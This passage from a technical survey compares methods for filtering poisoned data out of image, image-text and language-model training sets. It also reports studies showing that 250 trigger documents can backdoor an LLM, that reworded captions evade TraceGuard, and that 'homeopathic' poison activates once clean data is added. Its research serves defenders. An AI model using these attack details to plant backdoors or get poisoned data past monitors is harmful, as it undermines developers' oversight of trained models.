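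One of the failures has a normalised corruption ratio of 366% at a poison rate of 30%. If 30% of the whole dataset was poisoned, the highest possible ratio is 333%, so either the figure is wrong or the 30% is a share of something other than the whole dataset.

The real quantum hardware appears only in a speed test. On a 550-qubit optical machine, He and colleagues found that the calculation ran about 1,000 times faster than in simulation. They combined this with the time of a simulated run:

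| Part of the run | Simulated | Projected |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum step | 66.9 minutes | 0.07 minutes |
| Everything else | 2.1 minutes | 2.1 minutes |
| Total | 69 minutes | 2.17 minutes |

Meta-Sift took 3 minutes on the computer used for the test, so the projected saving is 28%. The saving could not exceed 30% even if the quantum step took no time, because the other steps would still take 2.1 minutes.

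The projection also assumes that the quantum machine responds instantly. Q-Detection calls it 3,568 times in one run, so a delay of only 14 milliseconds per call would eliminate the speed advantage over Meta-Sift. He et al. acknowledge that current quantum devices are poorly integrated with graphics cards, which makes such a delay likely.

The 69 minutes are partly due to a slow simulator and small batches. He and colleagues report an average training time of 70 seconds with a different simulator and batches four times as large, still without a quantum computer. A faster device could also save little time, because Meta-Sift's weight network has only 100 nodes and already needs little computation to train.

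### How much data the methods keep

The next table compares what the methods produce and how long they take. Times marked † are estimates based on the number of passes. The figures are for CIFAR-10, except those for Q-Detection (GTSRB) and Topological Invariance Sifting (five datasets). A dash means there is no comparable figure.

| Method | Output | Share of dataset kept | Poison in kept part | Clean accuracy | Time | Hardware | Outside data or model |
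|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Sift | Base set | 2% | 0% | Too small for training | 500 seconds | RTX 2080 Ti | None |
| Topological Invariance Sifting | Base set | 1% | 0% in 212 of 225 cases | Too small for training | Short run on a few layers† | – | Encoder |
| Q-Detection, 5,000 simulated qubits | Small training set | 10% | 0% | – | 69 minutes simulated, 2.17 projected (smaller version) | RTX 3090 and simulators | None |
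| ABCS | Training set | 54%–58% | 0%–0.54% | 94.1%–94.7% | 1.43 hours, with final training | RTX 3090 | None |
| CLIP-guided separation | Training set | About 70% | – | – | Five epochs and a CLIP pass, for the split only† | – | CLIP |
| HARVEY | Training set | 82%–92% | 0%–0.17% | 93.1%–94.0% | 0.95 hours, with final training | RTX 3090 | None |
| FLARE | Training set | 90%–92% | 0%–2.1% | – | One training run and clustering† | – | None |
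| Telltale, WaNet attack only | Training set | 95% | 0.14% | – | 1 to 1.3 training runs† | – | None |

The poison figures are not directly comparable, because HARVEY and FLARE started with data that was about 10% poison, while ABCS and Telltale started with 5%. Against WaNet, the normalised corruption ratio was 1.7% for HARVEY, 2.8% for Telltale and 4% for ABCS. The attacks also differ, and FLARE's worst result comes from an untargeted attack that the other training-set methods in the table did not face.

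The share of clean data a method keeps can vary a lot between datasets. On CIFAR-10, HARVEY discarded up to 9% of the clean images with a ResNet-18 and up to 11% with a smaller network. On Tiny-ImageNet, it discarded at most 1.3%, and only about 50 of 90,000 clean images under the BadNets attack.

### How much data a model needs

Keeping more clean data does not always make a better model. Zhao and Wressnegger used ABCS's score to select fixed shares of CIFAR-10 for training. Under the Blend attack, clean accuracy was 90.9% for a model trained on 30% of the data and 94.7% for one trained on 50%, which is about the same as training on everything.

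Keeping more data can also restore the backdoor. In a test of cumulative entropy without the unlearning step against WaNet, keeping 40% of the data greatly weakened the attack, and clean accuracy was already close to normal. Keeping 50% added little accuracy but brought in more poison, and the attack success rate was relatively high again.

A defender could stop at the smallest subset that gives acceptable accuracy. They can measure accuracy on held-out data without knowing which training examples are poisoned. This works less well when every class contains many rare cases, because losing them harms the model and average accuracy can hide the loss.

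He et al. trained models on sets of 4,000 images that Q-Detection and Meta-Sift each selected under a label-changing attack. With 20% of the data poisoned, the model trained on Q-Detection's images was about three percentage points more accurate. Neither set contained any poison, so the difference must come from which clean images each method picked, or from chance.

### Setting aside a fixed share

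Some methods remove the same share of the data whatever the attack. Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *End-to-End Anti-Backdoor Learning on Images and Time Series*, build on ABL but avoid its separate training phases. Their method, E2ABL, adds a second output to the early layers of the network, which learn triggers easily. This output trains on the whole dataset for a few epochs, and the method then scores each example by how fast its loss falls:

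Σ (*L*ᵢ − *L*ᵢ₋₁)/(*i* − 1)²,

where *L*ᵢ is the loss in epoch *i* and the sum starts at the second epoch. The division gives most of the weight to the earliest changes. If a poisoned image has losses of 2.3, 0.4 and 0.2, its score is −1.9/1 − 0.2/4 = −1.95. A clean image with losses of 2.3, 1.9 and 1.3 scores −0.4/1 − 0.6/4 = −0.55.

E2ABL sets aside the 20% of examples with the lowest scores and repeats this split after every epoch. It trains the second output on the examples it sets aside and the main output on the remaining 80%. It also tries to work out the correct labels of the set-aside examples and trains the main output on those too, so the main network still learns something from clean images that the method suspects by mistake.

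The effect of a fixed 20% cutoff depends on the true poison rate, which the defender doesn't know. The table assumes a dataset of 50,000 images and a perfect ranking, with all the poison at the top.

| Poison rate | Poisoned images | Clean images set aside | Poison left in the other 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 10,000 | 0% |
| 1% | 500 | 9,500 | 0% |
| 10% | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0% |
| 25% | 12,500 | 0 | 6.25% |

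Removing a fixed share of the data discards the most clean examples when the dataset is clean or nearly clean, and it can't remove all the poison when the poisoning rate is above 20%.

### What happens when there is no poison

Most datasets that a defender checks may contain no poison. Zhao and Wressnegger ran six defences on unpoisoned data, and the table gives the accuracy of the final models. The V&B method uses a poisoned model to help train a clean one.

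| Method | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.6% | 98.4% | 62.2% |
| ABL | 83.4% | 91.8% | 37.5% |
| DBD | 92.3% | 93.4% | 51.8% |
| CBD | 92.9% | 80.5% | 51.0% |
| V&B | 94.2% | 92.5% | 58.9% |
| HARVEY | 93.8% | 98.0% | 60.9% |
| ABCS | 94.8% | 98.1% | 61.2% |

HARVEY and ABCS cost at most 1.4 percentage points. Some of the others did serious damage, and CBD lost almost 18 points on GTSRB.

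ABL isolates only 1% of the data, but it lowered accuracy by 11 points on CIFAR-10 and 25 on Tiny-ImageNet. When no poison is present, the images it isolates are clean ones that the model has learned well, and ABL then trains the model to misclassify them. Its loss threshold may also keep the model from learning the other images properly. The number of images a method removes is therefore a poor guide to how much it lowers accuracy, unless the method simply leaves them out of training.

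Filters that only delete suspicious examples are easier to judge. FLARE and Telltale removed at most 1.24% of the images in an unpoisoned CIFAR-10, and losing that many is unlikely to affect accuracy much unless most of them are of one rare kind.

A defender can estimate how much clean data a filter will discard by running it on a similar dataset from a trusted source. Without such a dataset, they can compare the held-out accuracy of models trained with and without the filter. A large drop in accuracy suggests that the filter is discarding useful images, although it doesn't show whether the dataset also contained poison.

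### A small seed first, then the rest

A defender who needs a full training set can first use a sifter to find a small, very pure seed, then use that seed as the base set for a filter that sorts the rest of the data. T-Core does this, starting from the 1% that Topological Invariance Sifting selects. Meta-Sift could also supply the seed for confusion training or SCR. On CIFAR-10, this would add only about 9% of the time of a training run to the filter's running time.

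The first stage can reject nearly every doubtful image because the second stage can still accept those images later. But the second stage treats every image in the seed as clean, so a mistake in the seed can do far more harm than a later one.

Eight poisoned images raised I-BAU's attack success rate from 12.6% to 81.8%. If one seed in ten contained those images, the average success rate would be only 19.5%, even though one defender in ten would be left with a working backdoor and no warning.

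Mistakes can also multiply when the second stage adds images to the trusted set in several rounds. A poisoned image in the seed makes similar images look clean, and each poisoned image added this way can lead to more. In one test, T-Core's trusted set was much less pure when it held half of the data than when it held a fifth.

A seed without any poison can still make a filter remove clean images if the seed lacks variety, as Meta-Sift's might. Suppose a class has 4,500 images of typical dogs and 500 of hairless ones, and the seed contains only typical dogs. If the filter wrongly removes 1% of the typical dogs and 40% of the hairless ones, it loses 245 images, 200 of which show hairless dogs. It still keeps 95.1% of the class, so the overall retention rate looks good despite the large loss of hairless dogs.

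It also helps if the two stages rely on different signals. When Zhang and colleagues ran Meta-Sift with a fixed encoder, the seed in one class consisted almost entirely of SIG images. A filter that compared the rest of that class with this seed would probably treat the trigger as normal. Checking the labels with CLIP wouldn't help either, because SIG leaves them correct.

One quick check is to split the seed in half and run the second stage once with each half. If a few poisoned images all fall into one half, the two runs may classify many images differently, which would alert the defender to a problem. The check doubles the computation needed for the second stage, and it fails when both halves contain the same kind of poison, as they almost certainly would in the SIG case.

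## Filtering web-scale and language-model training data

Researchers built most of the methods above for datasets of about 50,000 images with one label each. Web data often has no classes. For example, a picture of a dog might come with the caption "Rex on his third birthday". Without classes, a defender can't take equal numbers of images from each class, compare an image with its class average or look for the class the attacker targeted.

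Training also takes far more computation. In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) needed about 100 hours of A100 GPU time to train one CLIP model on 2.3 million image-caption pairs. At that rate, training 100,000 models, as Khaddaj and colleagues did for each experiment, would take more than a thousand years on one GPU.

Finally, the behaviour an attacker wants may not appear in any single example. A language model can learn to answer in German from lists of numbers that contain no German words.

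### Why 99.99% purity can be too low

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, adding 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and several hundred random tokens (words or pieces of words), so that the model would learn to produce gibberish after the trigger.

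The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents and worked with 250, regardless of model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text but only 0.00016% of the largest's, because the larger models were trained on more text. In fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 also had little effect on how many poisoned ones the attack needed.

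Souly and colleagues tested simple backdoors in fairly small models. They didn't test whether the backdoors survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. In one experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor.

If the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share, purity is a poor measure of safety. A dataset filtered down to ten million documents at 99.99% purity would still contain 1,000 poisoned documents, four times the 250 that the attack needed. A dataset of the same size with only 250 poisoned documents would be 99.9975% pure before any filtering.

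Recall, the share of the poison that a filter removes, is more informative. An attacker who needs 250 poisoned documents to remain after filtering has to plant 2,500 if the filter removes 90% of them, and 25,000 if it removes 99%.

When poison is this rare, most small random samples are clean, which makes it easier to find a clean base set. But filtering becomes harder because the defender has to find nearly all of a tiny number of poisoned documents in a dataset that keeps growing.

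### Sparse neighbourhoods in image-text data

CLIP learns to give an image and its caption similar features. In the simplest attack that Huang and colleagues tested, the attacker pasted a small black-and-white patch onto the images in about 230 of the 2.3 million training pairs (0.01%) and gave them captions about bananas. The trained model then classified every test image with the patch as a banana.

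Their detector looks for images with few close neighbours:

1. Train a CLIP model on all the data, poison included.
2. For each image, draw a random batch of 2,048 pairs and compute the features of their images and captions.
3. Measure the distance from the image to its 16th-nearest neighbour in the batch.
4. Divide this by the same distance for each of its 16 nearest neighbours, and average the results.

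The poisoned images lie close together because they share a trigger, but at a poison rate of 0.01%, a random batch contains only 0.2 of them on average. The 16th-nearest neighbour of a poisoned image is therefore a clean example and is usually far away.

The division in step 4 protects unusual clean images. Suppose a poisoned image is 0.6 from its 16th-nearest neighbour, while its neighbours are each 0.3 from theirs. Its score is 2. A clean picture of a rare bird might also have a distance of 0.6, but if its neighbours are rare birds with distances of about 0.6, its score is about 1. A refinement called DAO raises each ratio to a power that depends on the number of directions in which the data varies around that neighbour.

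With a ResNet-50 as the image network, a random poisoned image had a higher DAO score than a random clean one at least 97% of the time in each of the ten attacks. For ABL's loss score, the figure was 28% to 64%. DAO did worse with a vision transformer, at 71% to 98%. But the defender can choose the network, and Huang and colleagues suggest using a ResNet-50 to clean the data even if the final model is of another type.

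They then removed the 10% of pairs with the highest scores and trained new models. Before filtering, the attacks had succeeded 67% to 100% of the time. Afterward, seven of the nine they re-tested succeeded at most 0.6% of the time, but a trigger that imitates a photo filter still worked 9.6% of the time and a mixture of three triggers worked 15% of the time. Clean accuracy fell by no more than one percentage point, even though the filter discarded about 230,000 pairs to remove at most a few thousand poisoned ones. Many of the discarded pairs may have been useless, such as placeholders for images that are no longer available.

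In the CC3M dataset, the detector also found a backdoor that apparently no attacker had planted. The dataset contains 798 similar pictures of birthday cakes with the same caption. Huang and colleagues reconstructed a trigger from them, and pasting it onto other pictures made their model match 92% of those pictures to the cake caption. The trigger worked 99% of the time on a public model trained on a larger dataset. A defender would probably want to remove an accidental backdoor like this too.

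Cleaning CC3M took 15 minutes on four A100 cards, counting only the scoring. Training the first CLIP model takes about 25 hours on the same cards, and training the final model takes about as long. Compared with training once, the method therefore adds one full training run, plus about 1% of a run for scoring.

The detector worked at higher poison rates than its explanation predicts. At 5%, a batch contains about 100 poisoned images, so a poisoned image's 16th-nearest neighbour should usually be another poisoned image. Yet the plain distance in step 3 still separated poisoned from clean images perfectly. At 10%, DAO fell to 65%, but using the 256th-nearest neighbour raised it to nearly 100%.

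### TraceGuard: filtering before any training

*TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) avoids the extra training run by computing features with a public CLIP model. It looks for the relationships an attack tends to create between examples when it uses many of them to teach the same thing.

Suppose an attacker gives many pictures of cats the caption "a photo of a dog". The images most similar to one of these pictures show cats, and most of their captions are about cats. TraceGuard uses six features to detect this kind of mismatch:

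- Two measure how well an example's caption fits the captions of similar images, and how well its image fits the images of similar captions.
- One measures how much the similarity drops when the method compares the same neighbours by caption instead of by image, or the reverse.
- One checks whether moving to similar images and then to similar captions leads to the same examples as moving in the opposite order.
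- One measures how common the example's most repeated phrase is in the whole dataset.
- One measures how much better the caption would fit if the defender deleted a single phrase, such as "dog".

The best feature depends on the attack, so TraceGuard combines the six features into five rankings and counts how many place each example in their top 10%. To decide how much of the dataset to remove, it tries several shares *p* and picks the one with the highest *p*(*c* − 2), where *c* is the average count among the removed examples minus the average among the rest. If *c* is 3.5 at 5%, 3.0 at 10% and 2.3 at 20%, the scores are 0.075, 0.10 and 0.06, so it chooses 10%. It then looks for a phrase that is common in the suspected examples but rare elsewhere, or for a sharp drop in a feature's values, and may use one of these to revise the set of suspected examples.

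| What the attacked model does | Attacks | Poisoned examples found | Clean examples wrongly removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches images with text | 8 | 91.3%–100% (average 98.7%) | 3.6%–5.3% (average 4.5%) |
| Writes text about images | 9 | 90.0%–100% (average 97.9%) | 0%–16.2% (average 6.3%) |
| Supplies image features for other tasks | 2 | 100% | 0%–10.0% (average 5.0%) |
| All | 19 | 90.0%–100% (average 98.4%) | 0%–16.2% (average 5.4%) |

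After training on the filtered data, 13 of the 19 attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time, though one of these had barely worked without filtering. TraceGuard failed most clearly against ToxicTextCLIP, which poisons only the text. It found 91% of the poison, but the attack's success rate rose slightly, from 93% to 94%. In a separate test, the success rate was 79% after removing only the poison that TraceGuard had detected and 1.6% after removing all of it, so less than a tenth of the poison is evidently enough for the attack to work.

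Li and colleagues also compared TraceGuard with Detect-CLIP, apparently Huang and colleagues' detector. Detect-CLIP found 4.8% of the poison in a simple patch attack while flagging 5% of the clean examples, which is no better than chance. Huang and colleagues, however, reported near-perfect results against a patch trigger. The results may differ because the detector needs features from a model that has learned the backdoor, but the comparison doesn't show whether this is the reason.

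TraceGuard's biggest weakness may be rare poison. It failed to detect an attack called BadCLIP++ at all four poison rates tested between 0% and 5%. Attacks on web data are likely to fall in that range, since Huang and colleagues cite estimates that poisoning 0.01% of a web dataset costs about $10 and 0.1% about $10,000.

It also discards 5% to 10% of the data in single-source datasets and 20% in a mixed one when there is no poison. This is partly by design, because the method defaults to the smallest share it tries when no split stands out.

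An attacker who knows the method can reword the captions to try to evade it. For one attack, using two alternative wordings cut the share of poison found from 100% to 13% and raised the attack's success rate after filtering from 1.6% to 16.5%. Changing both the images and the text in BadCLIP++, another attack, hid 99% of the poison but cut the attack's success rate without any defence from 87% to 8%.

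### GradSentry: the spread of a gradient

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, filter the data used to fine-tune a language model. They start from a model that already works, in most tests Llama-2-7B, and score each example separately before fine-tuning begins:

1. Compute the gradient of the example's loss for the model's output layer, which turns the model's internal features into a score for each possible next token.
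2. Keep one eighth of the rows and columns to save time.
3. Compute the 16 largest singular values, which measure how strongly the gradient acts in its main directions.
4. Divide them by their sum to get shares *p*ⱼ, and compute the spectral entropy, −Σ *p*ⱼ ln *p*ⱼ / ln 16.

The result is 0 if the whole gradient lies in one direction and 1 if it is spread evenly over 16. For example, with four singular values and ln 4 in place of ln 16, values of 8, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 give an entropy of 0.51, and values of 4, 3, 2 and 1 give 0.92. GradSentry would treat the second example as more suspicious. It makes a histogram of the entropies and puts the threshold in the valley between the low and high peaks, or at 0.7 if there is no clear valley.

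Zhao and colleagues argue that poisoned examples have gradients spread over more directions than clean ones, because the model has to learn from them both the normal task and the response to the trigger, while clean examples mostly reinforce what the model already does.

GradSentry was tested against four attacks on each of four question-answering datasets, which had 3,401 to 5,000 training examples each, 10% of them poisoned. It found every poisoned example in all 16 settings, and no attack worked after filtering. Judging from the reported scores, it wrongly removed about 8% to 10% of the clean examples in WebQA, a set of web-search questions, and at most 0.6% in the other three datasets.

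On datasets with no poison, it kept 97.17% of the examples on average. It kept more than 99% in three datasets and 89.36% in WebQA. Two methods that cluster examples kept only 79% and 73% on average.

GradSentry also found all the poison at rates from 1% to 90%. Most other methods need a clean majority, but GradSentry compares each example with what the model learned before fine-tuning, so the defender has to trust the original model.

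GradSentry might be detecting long answers in datasets where most answers are short, rather than poisoning itself. All four attacks tested lengthen the poisoned answers by adding the same invitation to click on a link at the end. Length can affect the entropy because the gradient is a sum with one term per token. If the loss covers only the answer, the gradient for a three-token answer has at most three nonzero singular values, so its entropy is at most ln 3 / ln 16, or 0.40. An attack that swaps one short answer for another would test whether the detection depends on length.

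Zhao and colleagues did test an attacker who knows the method, adds ordinary sentences to the question and puts part of the correct answer before the malicious text. GradSentry still found all the poison, but this test doesn't rule out the length explanation either, because the poisoned answers aren't shorter.

Scoring takes 20 to 50 milliseconds per example for a model with 7 billion parameters. Ten million examples of similar length would take about two to six days on one graphics card. The method is untested on pre-training, the first and largest stage of training. Documents at that stage are longer, and the defender has no trained model to start from unless they use someone else's.

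### When no single example looks harmful

A filter that judges examples one by one can miss harm that comes from their combined effect. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, created poison that survived 11 data-level defences, including one that used another model to paraphrase every example. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, found that data could pass a safety monitor and still make a small research model misaligned.

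In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) studied poison that only works once someone adds clean data. They told the language model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then asked it to continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The same model continued lists for other users without the German instruction. They kept only the answers that contained nothing but numbers, then fine-tuned fresh copies of the model on those answers.

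A model trained only on 5,000 of Michael's poisoned lists never answered ordinary questions in German. After 100,000 clean lists were added to the training data, it answered Michael in German 72.0% of the time and never answered other users in German. Longer training doesn't explain this, because training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps still produced no German answers. With Gemma-3-4b-it, a model about half the size, adding clean data raised the rate from 0% to 98.7%.

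They also held the dataset at 30,000 examples and varied the share that was poisoned. The rate was 0% with no poison, 58.7% with 30% poison, and 0% when every example was poisoned. A second set of runs gave 36.7% with 30% poison, so the exact peak rate is uncertain.

The effect also appears outside number lists. In one test, the poisoned examples showed a model gaming a task's grading, always under a prompt that asked it to do so. After training on these examples alone, Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time under that prompt. The rate was 15.7% when clean examples replaced 80% of the poisoned ones.

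It also appeared in a small image classifier. Clarke and colleagues labelled 500 handwritten digits from 0 to 4 as "7" and marked them with a white patch. The classifier learned to call those digits "7" whenever they had the patch, but it made the same mistake with only 9.8% of patched fives, sixes, eights and nines. When they added 9,000 clean digits from 0 to 4, the figure rose to 60.5%.

They explain this with a simple regression model. In the poisoned lists, the name Michael and the number task always occur together, so the model can attribute the German to either, and it tends to choose the task. Clean lists show the same task without German, which leaves the name as the explanation. The predicted strength of the backdoor is

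1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q n*꜀)),

where *n*ₚ and *n*꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* is how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* measure how strongly training resists attributing the German to the task and to the name. With the illustrative values *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, the prediction for 5,000 poisoned lists is 3% with no clean lists and 76% with 100,000 closely matching ones.

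### What this means for partial filtering

In the regression model, deleting poison never makes the backdoor stronger. But deleting most of the poison may weaken the backdoor very little. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 100,000 clean lists plus different numbers of poisoned ones. The table treats each run as the result of a filter that started with 5,000 poisoned lists and deleted only poisoned ones.

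| Poisoned lists left | Share of poison removed | Purity after filtering | German answers to Michael |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0% | 95.2% | 72.0% |
| 1,500 | 70% | 98.5% | 70.0% |
| 650 | 87% | 99.4% | 32.7% |
| 500 | 90% | 99.5% | 18.0% |
| 400 | 92% | 99.6% | 0.0% |

Removing 70% of the poison barely weakens the backdoor, while removing 92% eliminates it. A defender can't rely on staying below 400 poisoned examples, because the minimum needed for the backdoor changed with the model and the number of examples in each training step. Souly and colleagues' more direct attack needed only 250 documents.

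Replacing the deleted examples is riskier. Suppose all 30,000 examples from a supplier are poisoned, a filter removes 70% of them, and the defender replaces those with clean examples of the same kind. In the test with a fixed dataset size, that change raised the rate of German answers from 0% to 58.7%. Using unrelated data instead would be safer, since the rate was 0% when general instructions replaced all the clean lists, but most real datasets already contain some closely matching clean examples.

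The results also cast doubt on checking suspicious data by training a small model on it and seeing whether anything goes wrong. Michael's 5,000 lists would pass that test. To catch them, a defender would have to train on the mixture they plan to use and include the trigger in their test questions, but they usually don't know the trigger.

For all of these results, Clarke and colleagues used small models and poison they made themselves, and they didn't test pre-training. Enough poison can also work without any clean data, as when Gemma began to answer Michael in German after training on about 50,000 poisoned lists alone. Very heavy dilution weakens the effect again. With 500 poisoned lists, the highest rates in two runs were 10% and 24% with 25,000 clean lists, but 0% and 2% with 200,000.
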